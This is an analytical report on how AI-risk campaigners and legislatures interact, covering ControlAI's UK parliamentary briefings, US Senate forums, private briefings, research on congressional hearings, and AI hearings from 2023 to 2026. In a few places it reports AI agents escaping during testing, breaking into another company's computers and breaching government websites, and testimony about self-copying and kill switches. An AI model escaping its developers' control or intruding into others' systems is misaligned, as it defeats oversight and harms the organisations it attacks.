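ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a three-paragraph statement. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for action against the risk of extinction. It also says that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

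About one in three of the first 70 or so parliamentarians García Martínez met supported the text, although staffers and MPs who saw it beforehand had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The number of supporters had passed 100 by February 2026. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* puts it at more than 110 and says that the organisation as a whole briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. The report also credits ControlAI's work with leading to hearings in Canada.

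García Martínez says the first few supporters were the hardest to win, because they couldn't point to colleagues who had already signed. Once there were about 10 supporters, the number grew in step with the briefings until it reached 40 to 50. It then grew faster, as supporters introduced their colleagues, MPs saw people they trusted on the list, and more constituents wrote to their MPs through a tool on ControlAI's website.

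Her own figures roughly support this. A third of 70 is about 23 supporters in the roughly six months from November 2024, when she began systematic briefings, to mid-May 2025. The campaign passed 100 around December, so it gained at least 75 more in about seven months, or about eleven a month, up from about four. García Martínez gave only around 70 more first briefings between May and the following February, fewer than the number of new supporters. Some of the new supporters must therefore have signed long after meeting her, after meeting one of her colleagues, or without a briefing at all.

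However, the briefings may not have caused the faster growth. García Martínez herself points to the spread of sexualised deepfakes and AI's growing presence in daily life, which would have made the statement easier to sign even if no supporter had spoken to a colleague. She gives no month-by-month count, so the turning point at 40 to 50 is her impression of when the work became easier.

Signing was easy, especially for members of the governing party, because the first paragraph only reported accurately what other people had said and the last asked the government to do what it had already promised. ControlAI now argues for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the 100 people who signed the earlier text would not necessarily vote for one. But some parliamentarians have gone further than the text they signed. García Martínez reports that MPs called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper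 articles in December 2025. The House of Lords discussed the threat in two debates the following month, one of them on an international moratorium.

### Who accepts a meeting

The parliamentarians in these figures chose to spend 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI, so they were probably more open to the subject than colleagues who ignored the invitation. A third of those briefed signed, but that rate can't be applied to Parliament as a whole. García Martínez does not say how many people she wrote to. If she approached several hundred to get her first 70 meetings, a few per cent of those she invited would have signed.

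The legislatures are also large. About 59 of her 140 briefings were with MPs or their staff, in a House of Commons of 650. About 49 were with the House of Lords, which had more than 800 members, and about 31 were with the devolved legislatures, which had 279 between them. She had reached about 8 per cent of the roughly 1,730 people who sat in these bodies, and about 6 per cent supported the campaign. A hundred supporters can keep raising a subject in debates, but they cannot pass a bill in a system where ministers control the timetable.

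Both authors believe in the cause they are reporting on, and García Martínez was also describing her employer's success. But her most important figures are easier to trust than Orpheus's because outsiders can check them. Supporters sign the statement publicly, and Hansard records what they say in debates. Nobody outside the meetings can verify Orpheus's claim that a tenth of the offices in Washington were considering a bill.

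The two accounts show that many politicians will listen and that some will then take a public position. Neither account has a comparison group, so we can't tell how many of those politicians would have taken a position anyway in a period when AI was constantly in the news. A campaign could easily create a comparison group by listing the members it wants to meet, contacting a randomly chosen half first, and comparing what the two halves say in public six months later.

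### The Senate's closed forums

Some organisers brief many legislators or staffers at once. Universities run courses, such as the August boot camp for Congress at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), which included sessions on health care and robots. The most ambitious attempt came from Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader in 2023, who formed the Senate AI Working Group with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The group began that summer with three educational briefings, including the first classified briefing on AI for all senators. Its members wanted to supplement the committees' work because AI did not fall neatly under any one committee.

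After one of these sessions, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was hesitant to pass any law regulating AI yet but said he had an open mind, according to NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI*.

Nine "AI Insight Forums" followed between September and December 2023, with more than 150 participants from companies, universities, unions and campaign groups. The press and public could not attend, but the organisers published written statements from participants. Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg came to the first forum, as did more than 60 senators, who had to submit their questions in writing. When Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, they all raised their hands. He had not asked about any particular rule, so they agreed less than it appeared. Senator Josh Hawley stayed away and called the event a giant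 cocktail party for big technology companies.

One of the December forums dealt with "doomsday scenarios". In its roadmap, published in May 2024, the working group asked committees to work out when developers should have to test a model before releasing it. Its most concrete recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. The roadmap contained no bill, and critics complained that eight months of closed meetings had produced only a list of topics.

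The senators could reply that they had promised only a roadmap and that the committees had to write the laws. But by May 2024 the alarm of the previous spring was a year old, and an election was six months away. Republicans won the Senate in that election, which ended Schumer's control of its timetable, and the outgoing Congress never passed a general law on advanced AI. The forums gave senators of both parties a shared introduction to the subject while they were curious about it, but postponed the argument over which rule to adopt, the stage at which support usually declines.

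### A roundtable in the House

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee invited company executives and academics to a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". A roundtable is less formal than a hearing, and this one attracted little notice while Congress was arguing about surveillance and the war with Iran. But it was not secret. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) quotes members by name.

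The legislators' concerns had little in common. James Walkinshaw of Virginia was alarmed that federal employees might be putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons of South Carolina asked whether it should be illegal to use a person's likeness in AI pornography. John McGuire of Virginia feared that a model with moral objections might stop American forces from using lethal force. Eric Burlison of Missouri compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

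Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill us, but wanted the government to pay for serious research into AI safety. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said he did not have faith in Congress to put common-sense safeguards in place.

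The members were clearly interested, and some were frightened. But a bill about pornographic images would not satisfy Walkinshaw, let alone Crane, and a chair faced with a long list of separate worries has no obvious place to start. In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was crowded, and the members had no single proposal to unite behind.

### Sanders's panel and private briefing

Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on the danger of losing control over AI and streamed it live. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a discussion of about 75 minutes with Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined by video. Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at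 10 to 20 per cent, and all four panelists agreed that warnings like his were not overstated. Xue added that it was inaccurate to say the United States and China were in a race.

This agreement is weak evidence of what researchers in general think, because Sanders had chosen the speakers and none of them took the other side, as LeCun would have. Sanders also complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate, although the Senate had held a forum on it in December 2023. He may not have thought the forum serious, but it was also easy to forget because it was closed to the public.

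On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post, Sanders invited all senators to his next event, a private one-hour briefing scheduled for 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, names the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

He invited both parties, and House members also came, but almost everyone who attended was a Democrat. Kennedy was the only Republican, according to *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS that draws on NBC News. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had perhaps a year to put safeguards in place, and he called the Hugging Face attack a small Chernobyl. Kennedy said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI endangering humanity had to be taken seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a worldwide solution.

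Kennedy was reluctant to pass any law in 2023, but he now had his own bill for an AI "kill switch" and had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Kennedy is on record after a briefing at each end of this period, but three years of progress in AI and the break-in at Hugging Face came in between, so the briefings may not explain his change of position.

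Sanders's own proposals did not come from the September briefing either. He already had a bill to pause AI development, and on 15 September, the day before the briefing, he told a rally in Washington that he would introduce another to ban superintelligence permanently, as WVIA's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports. He and Representative Greg Casar presented the second bill on 23 September. That bill would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

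Kennedy was the only Republican at the briefing, so the party leaders with the power to advance a bill were absent. SBS reports that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Ted Cruz, who chaired its commerce committee, were discussing AI legislation with Democratic colleagues. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had said the weekend before that companies should police safety themselves and that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that two weeks after the briefing he was still promising "steady hands" but no legislation. The event gave Democrats who were already worried a chance to hear from Hinton and to tell reporters about their concerns. There is no sign that it changed what Congress did that month.

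### Frank questions and public scrutiny

The best argument for meeting in private is that politicians can admit ignorance. A legislator who asks on camera what a large language model is may see the clip in an opponent's advertisement. García Martínez found that parliamentarians and staffers welcomed a setting where they could ask "silly questions", and those Orpheus met were grateful for one too. Privacy also lets members think aloud before taking a position, and some security information is classified. Still, Crane and Burlison spoke quite freely at a roundtable where a reporter was taking notes, so privacy may matter less to some members than to others.

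No opponent is present at a private meeting to correct mistakes. García Martínez chooses which poll to show and which experts to cite, and company representatives do the same. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met privately with members of the House Homeland Security Committee in March 2026 to discuss AI and national security. Anthropic was then suing the Pentagon and campaigning for tighter limits on sharing technology with other countries. Clark may have been accurate, but neither the Pentagon nor the companies that opposed those limits could hear what he said and respond. The absence of opponents mattered less at Sanders's briefing, because Cotra's fellow investigators had already published their findings on the Hugging Face attack.

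Private meetings are harder to defend when they replace public questioning. Jensen Huang of Nvidia declined to testify at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI on 11 June 2026 and then had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked whether he had been lobbying senators to kill bills that would restrict chip sales to China. Warren supports such restrictions, so she was not a neutral critic, and she later attended Sanders's private briefing herself. But Hinton's speaking privately disadvantaged nobody, whereas Huang had a direct financial interest in the bills and had turned down the chance to answer questions about them in public.

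Disclosure rules reveal little about these briefings. British ministers must publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, but ordinary MPs need not. American lobbyists must file quarterly reports on the subjects they raised and whether they contacted the House or the Senate. They do not have to name the members they met or describe what they said.

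## What a public hearing does, and the evidence on its effects

Unlike a briefing, a public hearing puts a witness's claims in a record that anyone can read, and critics can answer them. American committees hold hundreds of hearings a year, and most lead to no law. Political scientists have measured whom committees invite, how members behave when the public is watching and whether government agencies improve afterwards. They know much less about whether hearings produce new laws.

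### How an American hearing comes about

The chair of a committee decides whether to hold a hearing. Napolio and Rezaee note in *Extremists and Participation in Congressional Oversight Hearings* that the rules of Congress require one in only a few situations, such as when a committee considers the annual budget resolution. Any other member can send the chair a memorandum asking for a hearing and suggesting its scope, witnesses and date, but the chair can refuse. Committees hold hearings to collect information and opinions on legislation, to check on government agencies, to investigate events and, in the Senate, to consider the president's nominees.

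Staffers then look for witnesses. Ban, Park and You explain in *How Are Politicians Informed?* that members of the majority party can recommend people but the chair has the final say. Since 1970 the rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Most hearings last only a day, so chairs usually let the minority choose one of the witnesses. Some chairs want witnesses with a range of opinions, while others want only witnesses who agree with them. A researcher who has already briefed the committee's staff is easy to invite.

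Many witnesses are eager to testify, but others decline the invitation, as Jensen Huang of Nvidia did in June 2026. The committee can then issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents, and anyone who defies it risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. Committees seldom subpoena outside experts, who gain little from staying away.

Witnesses submit written testimony before the hearing and then summarise it aloud, usually in five minutes. The written version is often far longer. In *Article One* (2021), the House of Representatives' printed record of a hearing on how Congress could improve its own oversight, three witnesses' oral statements take up about seven pages and their written statements about 36. Few people read all the written testimony at the time, but a staffer drafting a bill a year later may find it more useful than the video of the hearing.

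Each member of a House committee normally gets five minutes for questions, and the witness's answers come out of the same five minutes. Senators often get slightly longer. The parties take turns, and with 40 members present, one round takes more than three hours. A member who gets an evasive answer may have only seconds left to press the point, and the next member often changes the subject. Witnesses who dislike a question can talk until the time runs out. After the hearing, members may send written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee can print the answers with the transcript. Written questions allow for more detail, but the answers arrive weeks later, when reporters have turned to other stories and the witness's lawyers have had time to edit them.

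Many members do not attend hearings. A House committee usually needs only two members in the room to hear testimony, and a Senate committee often needs only one. Napolio and Rezaee examined full-committee hearings between 1999 and 2016 and found that the average member spoke in only about a quarter of their committees' hearings. Members at the ideological extremes took part more than moderates, even in hearings with an agency's inspector general or Congress's auditors, where the discussion is more likely to concern how a programme is working. Napolio and Rezaee think members with extreme views put more effort into hearings because they have little chance of passing laws they like. If so, the members who ask the most questions about a new danger may not be the ones whose votes would decide a bill.

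### How a British inquiry differs

A House of Commons select committee inquiry usually lasts months. The committee publishes a list of questions and invites anyone to send written evidence, then questions witnesses at several public sessions. These committees are small, often with about 11 members, and the members divide the topics among themselves beforehand, so one member can stay with a subject until the witness has answered.

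The inquiry ends with a report, which members of all parties usually agree on. Ministers normally reply within two months and must publicly explain why they reject any recommendation. An American hearing may produce only a transcript, and nobody has to respond to it.

### What members can use a hearing for

A hearing's official purpose is to inform members. A report could give them the same facts, but a hearing reserves time in their schedules and obliges their staff to prepare. It also lets the chair frame the problem through the choice of witnesses. Members will probably ask about China if the first witnesses on a new technology are generals, and about children if the witnesses are parents, and each framing suggests a different rule. Ban and colleagues cite earlier research in which witnesses' conflicts over how to frame an issue affected what Congress did about it.

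Committees also compete for jurisdiction. When a new technology doesn't clearly belong to any of them, a chair who holds the first hearings, and whose staff learns the subject, has a better claim to it when a bill arrives. Jeffery Talbert, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner described this use of hearings in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (1995). A sudden rise in hearings on a technology may therefore reflect rivalry between chairs as well as concern about danger.

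Members can use a hearing to get a statement on the record and to win publicity. A House subcommittee hearing on smoking did both on 14 April 1994, when the heads of seven American tobacco companies said under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Pictures of the hearing became famous, and the denial grew more embarrassing as the companies' internal documents came out. But the Democrats lost the House that November, and Henry Waxman lost his position as the subcommittee's chairman. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration general power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

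Sometimes companies change their behaviour without a law. In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games, and early the next year Lieberman introduced a bill for a federal commission on ratings. The industry set up its own ratings board in 1994, and Congress never passed the bill. The companies had good reason to think a law might follow if they did nothing. Their commitment was voluntary, and putting age labels on boxes cost them little. An industry would have more reason to resist if members of Congress wanted it to stop making its most profitable product.

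### Whom committees invite

In the largest study of witnesses, Ban and colleagues collected the names and employers of 755,540 people who testified at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types. Federal officials made up about 25 per cent, corporations nearly 9 per cent, trade associations (which represent whole industries) 6.5 per cent, and think tanks and universities together about 8.5 per cent. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, partly because Congress cut the number of subcommittees in 1995, so outside experts now compete for far fewer places.

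Ban and colleagues studied when committees seek analytical information, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could prove wrong, as opposed to personal stories. In transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016, they counted words that tend to occur in analysis. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, and private citizens and representatives of religious groups the lowest. The difference was modest. In a statement of average length, about 1,923 words, an official would use about 32 more analytical words than a private citizen. The word count also doesn't measure the quality of the analysis.

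The study then compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings that had no bill under consideration. It excluded hearings mainly meant to oversee or investigate an agency, and adjusted for the committee, the subject and the two-year term of Congress. Committees considering a bill invited more witnesses and a more varied mix of them. A larger share came from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups, and a smaller share from federal agencies, think tanks, universities and corporations.

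Ban and colleagues' explanation for this is that a chair wants to know what would work before committing to a bill, and afterwards needs to know who will support it and who will fight it. This is plausible, but the records contain no direct evidence of what chairs intended. Unions and trade associations may also ask to testify more often once there is a bill that could help or hurt their members.

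Either way, researchers with a warning have their best chance of an invitation before anyone has written a bill. Once a committee is debating a bill's clauses, researchers make up a smaller share of the witnesses, although some of the technical decisions that matter most to them are still to come. Corporations also testify more at the early stage, so researchers will probably appear alongside them.

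Party politics also affects the choice of witnesses. When the president belonged to a different party from the House majority, the share of federal officials among witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower. The share from think tanks and universities was two percentage points higher, a large rise on an average of 9.3 per cent. The decline in officials was concentrated in subjects that the president had emphasised in State of the Union speeches. On other subjects, the president's party made little difference. Committees apparently did not want to give an opposing president's officials a platform on his main issues, and gave some of their places to outside researchers. Ban, Park and You (2025) write in *How Congress Gathers Information*, a summary of their book on the same data, that legislators choose witnesses who suit their goals. An invitation to testify is therefore weak evidence that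 a committee has an open mind.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study emerging technologies and advise it on scientific questions. Committees could ask the office for a report, but individual members could not. Its staff also helped committees find scientists and make sense of experts who disagreed. Republicans won control of the House in 1994 on a promise to shrink the government, and the following year they ended the office's funding.

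Ban and colleagues used the closure to test what happens when a legislature loses expertise. Some committees had relied on the office far more than others. Between 1990 and 1995, the House committees on energy and commerce and on science requested 55 reports, while the small business committee requested one. They compared how the witnesses called by the two heavy users changed between 1987 and 2000 with how witnesses changed at other House committees. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the committees equally, such as a general decline in the number of witnesses.

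After losing this advice, the two committees called fewer outside scientists, rather than more to replace it. Their share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24 per cent relative to the other committees. The average share before the closure was 7.3 per cent, so a drop of that size would leave it at about 5.5 per cent. The total number of witnesses at their hearings also fell at first but then recovered, while the shortage of researchers continued.

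The likely explanation is that to find experts, a committee needs someone who knows which scientists work on a question, which of them are respected and who can explain the subject to a politician. The Republicans had cut committee staff at the same time, which left fewer people to take over this work. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the House science committee in 2019, said that "committee staff are not a replacement for OTA".

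The test has a weakness, because only two committees in it had relied heavily on the office, and both got new Republican chairs in 1995. If those two chairs cared less about academic witnesses than the other new chairs did, the figures would look the same. The result fits what former users said about the office, but it doesn't settle the question on its own.

Congress never revived the office, although the Government Accountability Office, its auditor, set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. When committees turned to advanced AI in 2023, their staff had to choose among competing experts without the kind of help their predecessors had in 1990.

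### Speeches aimed at voters

Members often use their five minutes to make a speech. At a House hearing in October 2021 on the government's response to Hurricane Ida, Ralph Norman of South Carolina was supposed to question the head of the federal disaster agency, but instead talked about the border, inflation and Afghanistan. Park's *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* uses this example and examines why members behave this way.

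Park counts a statement as grandstanding if the speaker praises or denounces a person or institution, takes a position on subjective grounds, or asks a question meant to embarrass the witness. She took 3,000 paragraphs from hearings and paid 169 online workers to choose which of two sounded more like grandstanding. She then trained computer models on their 30,000 choices and used the models to score more than a million statements from 12,821 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. On 300 paragraphs she had set aside, the models' scores correlated at 0.70 with the human scores, which is good enough for averages over a whole term but unreliable for a single remark.

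Members who grandstanded more in one two-year term than in their other terms tended to win a larger share of the vote at the next election. Their record of getting bills through Congress made no difference to their vote share. Organised donors ignored the speeches and gave more to effective legislators. Because Park compared each member's terms with one another, a lasting trait such as charm cannot explain the result. Something temporary might, such as a scandal that angered a member's voters and also gave the member more to grandstand about.

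Hardly any voters watch whole hearings. In a supplement to the article, Park points out that members have other ways to spread what they said. As one example, she looked at *Washington Post* reports of hearings on ten randomly chosen days in 2019. A clip of a fierce exchange can also reach far more people online than were in the room.

Some members are more tempted to grandstand than others. Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, argues that members turn to political messages when they have little power over legislation. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) reports that these are mostly backbenchers and members of the minority party. A hearing may offer them nothing except the chance to give a speech.

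The subject of the hearing also matters. LSE's *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (2024), in which researchers summarize another study of their own, links grandstanding to hearings that lack a specific proposal and predicts that it will continue unless members focus on one. The findings on witnesses show that committees call more researchers when there is no bill, but that is also when members have the least reason to ask them precise questions. A witness who brings a short draft proposal may get better questions, much as Orpheus concluded about private briefings.

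Grandstanding can sometimes be useful. Napolio and Rezaee argue that even by giving a speech, members tell the testifying official what they want the agency to do. An angry speech may also show a company that a subject has become politically dangerous. But grandstanding won't help members understand a technology, and it uses up time they could have spent asking how the technology works.

### Whether agencies improve afterwards

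The best measurements of the effects of hearings concern government agencies. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein 2018) starts with car tyre safety. After defective Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress passed a law in 2000 that required the road safety agency to build a system for collecting reports of defects by mid-2002. The agency was slow, and in February 2002 members of a House subcommittee criticised its head in public. It finished the first phase within nine months. Members at the same hearing also complained about a late rule on tyre-pressure warnings, but the agency still had no valid rule in September 2004. Depending on which outcome is cited, the case could be used to argue that hearings work or that they don't.

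Feinstein therefore collected 14,431 agency failings, which he calls infractions, from 1991 to 2012. He found them in reports by inspectors general, lists of problems from Congress's auditors, and critical editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each one, he checked whether a committee held a hearing on the same agency and type of problem within a year, and whether the problem came up again in the year after that.

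Because committees may choose problems that are unusually easy or hard to fix, Feinstein paired each failing that got a hearing with a similar one that did not. Both had to concern the same subject and fall in the same two-year Congress, and he matched them as closely as he could on nine other factors, including press attention and the political distance between the agency and the committee. Failings that got a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur. He estimates that hearings prevented about 47 repeat failings a year, when agencies committed an average of 656 failings a year and 239 of those recurred.

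Feinstein acknowledges that his matching cannot account for some factors, such as how much a problem matters to a party's donors. His measure is also limited because it counts a failing as having recurred only if an auditor or an editorial writer mentions that kind of problem at that agency again. If newspapers stop writing about a subject once a committee has dealt with it, the failing disappears from the data even if the agency hasn't fixed it.

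Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, an outcome that is easier to measure. These are payments an agency makes to the wrong person, in the wrong amount or without the required checks, and they came to $247 billion in the 2022 financial year. Both parties want fewer of them, so the definition of success is not in dispute. Using payment records from 2000 to 2021, Ban and Hill tested whether an agency's error rate fell after one of its officials had to testify about the problem, compared with agencies whose officials did not.

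The rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each year after a hearing in the comparison of whole agencies, and by about 0.17 points in the comparison of individual programmes. The study describes this effect as small. The average rate across programmes rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021, despite dozens of hearings and several laws in between. In the year of the hearing, the estimated rate went up slightly, perhaps because officials began to look harder for errors, but this estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

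The estimated size of the effect depends on the method. If the decline continued at 0.1 points a year, it would reach one point after ten years. When Ban and Hill instead estimated a single lasting drop, they got 1.5 points. That would be a useful improvement. But they also tried a newer method, designed to avoid comparing agencies that had just had a hearing with agencies that had had one earlier, and found no substantial effect. That estimate was very imprecise, so it doesn't rule out a real effect.

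The staffers whom Ban and Hill interviewed were more confident. The chief oversight lawyer for one committee told them that "when we yell at the [agency], it actually does matter". Another said that agencies do not give a problem priority without public attention. The staffers had reason to think well of their own work, but their account suggests that a hearing could have an effect by leading senior officials to give a dull problem higher priority. Feinstein's larger estimate is compatible with this, because many of the failings he studied were narrower than a whole department's payment systems and probably easier to correct.

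### How often British ministers accept recommendations

*Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London, tracked individual written recommendations from seven British House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations, and a similar share took effect. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, but about a third of those calling for a significant change of policy also succeeded.

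This success rate is higher than a noisy hearing might suggest. But it measures agreement, which can have causes other than the committee's influence. A department may already have planned what the committee asks for, and committees that want to look effective can ask for things that ministers are likely to grant. The count can also miss influence. An official who expects hard questions from a committee may change a policy before it is published, so the change never appears as a recommendation.

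### Why new laws are a different matter

None of these results shows that a hearing makes a new law more likely. An agency already has a law to carry out, and it depends on Congress for its money and powers. Feinstein presumes that hearings work largely because officials fear Congress will punish them for not changing, and he found that committees hold hearings more often when this threat is credible. A private company does not get its budget from Congress, and its executives may reasonably doubt the threat if Congress has never managed to regulate their industry.

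In the early phase of concern, legislators also have to act. A hearing may convince every member in the room, but the leaders who control the legislative schedule may never have seen it. Ban and Hill chose improper payments because nearly everyone in Congress wants fewer of them, whereas a proposal to restrict a profitable new technology starts without that agreement.

Counting the laws that follow hearings would not show what effect the hearings had, because chairs tend to hold hearings on bills they already intend to pass. Those bills would pass more often than others even if no member listened to the testimony. A fair test would compare pairs of similar bills with equal support, where only one bill in each pair got a hearing. Such pairs are hard to find because a chair's decision to hold a hearing is itself a sign of support.

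Case studies provide some evidence of hearings' effects. Ban and colleagues cite the sociologist Paul Burstein's work on laws against job discrimination as evidence that information from hearings can change a bill's contents. A historian with the drafts and transcripts can sometimes trace a clause to a particular witness, which is good evidence that the witness influenced the wording. It is harder to show that the bill would have failed without the hearing, and we can't learn from a few well-chosen cases how often hearings change anything.

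## Hearings on advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, legislators held many hearings on AI, covering subjects from copyright to weapons. The seven in this table and one in Canada deal most directly with frontier models and who should control them. Congress had passed none of the American proposals by early December 2026.

| Hearing | Trigger | Main witnesses | Main proposals | What followed |
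|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 May 2023 | ChatGPT and the pause letter | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Licences for the most capable models; safety review before release | Two senators published a licensing framework in September |
| Same subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | Next in a series, four days after companies made voluntary commitments | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Compulsory testing, a regulator, a kill switch | The same framework |
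| US Senate Commerce Committee, 8 May 2025 | Competition with China | Altman, Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | One light federal framework; help with building data centres | The House voted to block state AI laws, but the Senate refused |
| US House China committee, 25 June 2025 | Competition with China | Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Thomas Mahnken (a defence think tank) | An "AGI Safety Act" | No safety law |
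| US Senate "Rogue AI" hearing, 30 September 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Chris Painter (METR), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | Liability, public reporting of incidents, less computing power for automating AI research | No agreed next step |
| New York City Council, 5 October 2026 | Lack of federal rules | Three former AI company employees; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Outside safety checks and a human-operated shutdown | Ten bills under consideration |
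| Australian joint committee, 6 October 2026 | A planned inquiry, then OpenAI's breach of government websites | Jason Kwon (OpenAI), Dave Orr (Anthropic) | Compulsory reporting of incidents | The government was considering a reporting rule |

### Licences for the most capable models

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened the May 2023 hearing with a recording of software imitating his voice and reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

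John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent audits to check that companies met them. When Kennedy asked whether he was qualified to run such a system, Altman said he loved his current job.

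Marcus, a psychologist who had founded an AI company and often criticised the industry, wanted a safety review before a model's wide release, like the one for new medicines, and an agency able to recall models afterwards. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred what she called precision regulation, or rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Such rules could cover a bank that lets AI decide who gets a loan, but would help much less with a model that escapes during testing, before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

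Altman did not volunteer his worst fear. Blumenthal read out an old statement of his that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then suggested that he might have meant its effect on jobs, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman still had not said what he feared most, and Altman said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world. He did not mention extinction, though he signed the statement about it two weeks later. A senator who met with Altman alone might have left thinking that unemployment was his main concern.

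No company witness at the July hearing opposed new rules. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, and asked for mandatory testing and audits. Bengio told the senators that he and others had shortened their estimates of how long AI would take to match human intelligence, and that it might take only a few years. Russell wanted a regulator and a mandatory kill switch that would shut a system down if it broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, no federal law required such a switch.

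In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed that an independent body license advanced general-purpose models. Their one-page framework never became law, but it included the main idea of Altman's testimony at the hearing they had led. The idea may not have come from him alone, because Senator Lindsey Graham also pressed for a licensing agency at that hearing and Microsoft endorsed licensing soon afterwards.

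### Whether the industry shaped the senators' beliefs

Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. The later ones covered legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of insiders. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from all six. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs that companies and senators shared.

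Three beliefs recurred. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal gave the same two examples without that caveat. Another belief was that nobody can stop AI's development. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause and compared the industry to a gold rush. The third was that the United States was in a rivalry with China in which American companies and values had to prevail. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation, which he contrasted with America's market-driven tradition.

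Leach argues that the industry used these beliefs to make strict rules seem impossible or un-American, and that senators adopted the beliefs. In the abstract, Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". In the text, Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but also says that 21 people testified. The appendix lists 21 people and classes eight of them, or 38 per cent, as technology industry only. Three others, including Bengio, had ties to the industry as well as another role, and two had left it. Adding all five makes 13, or 62 per cent, almost the same share as ten of sixteen. But one of the two who had left was William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who criticised the company's approach to safety, so he hardly represented the industry.

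The eight also had different interests. Ben Colman's company, Reality Defender, sells software that detects deepfakes, so a law against deepfakes could bring it customers.

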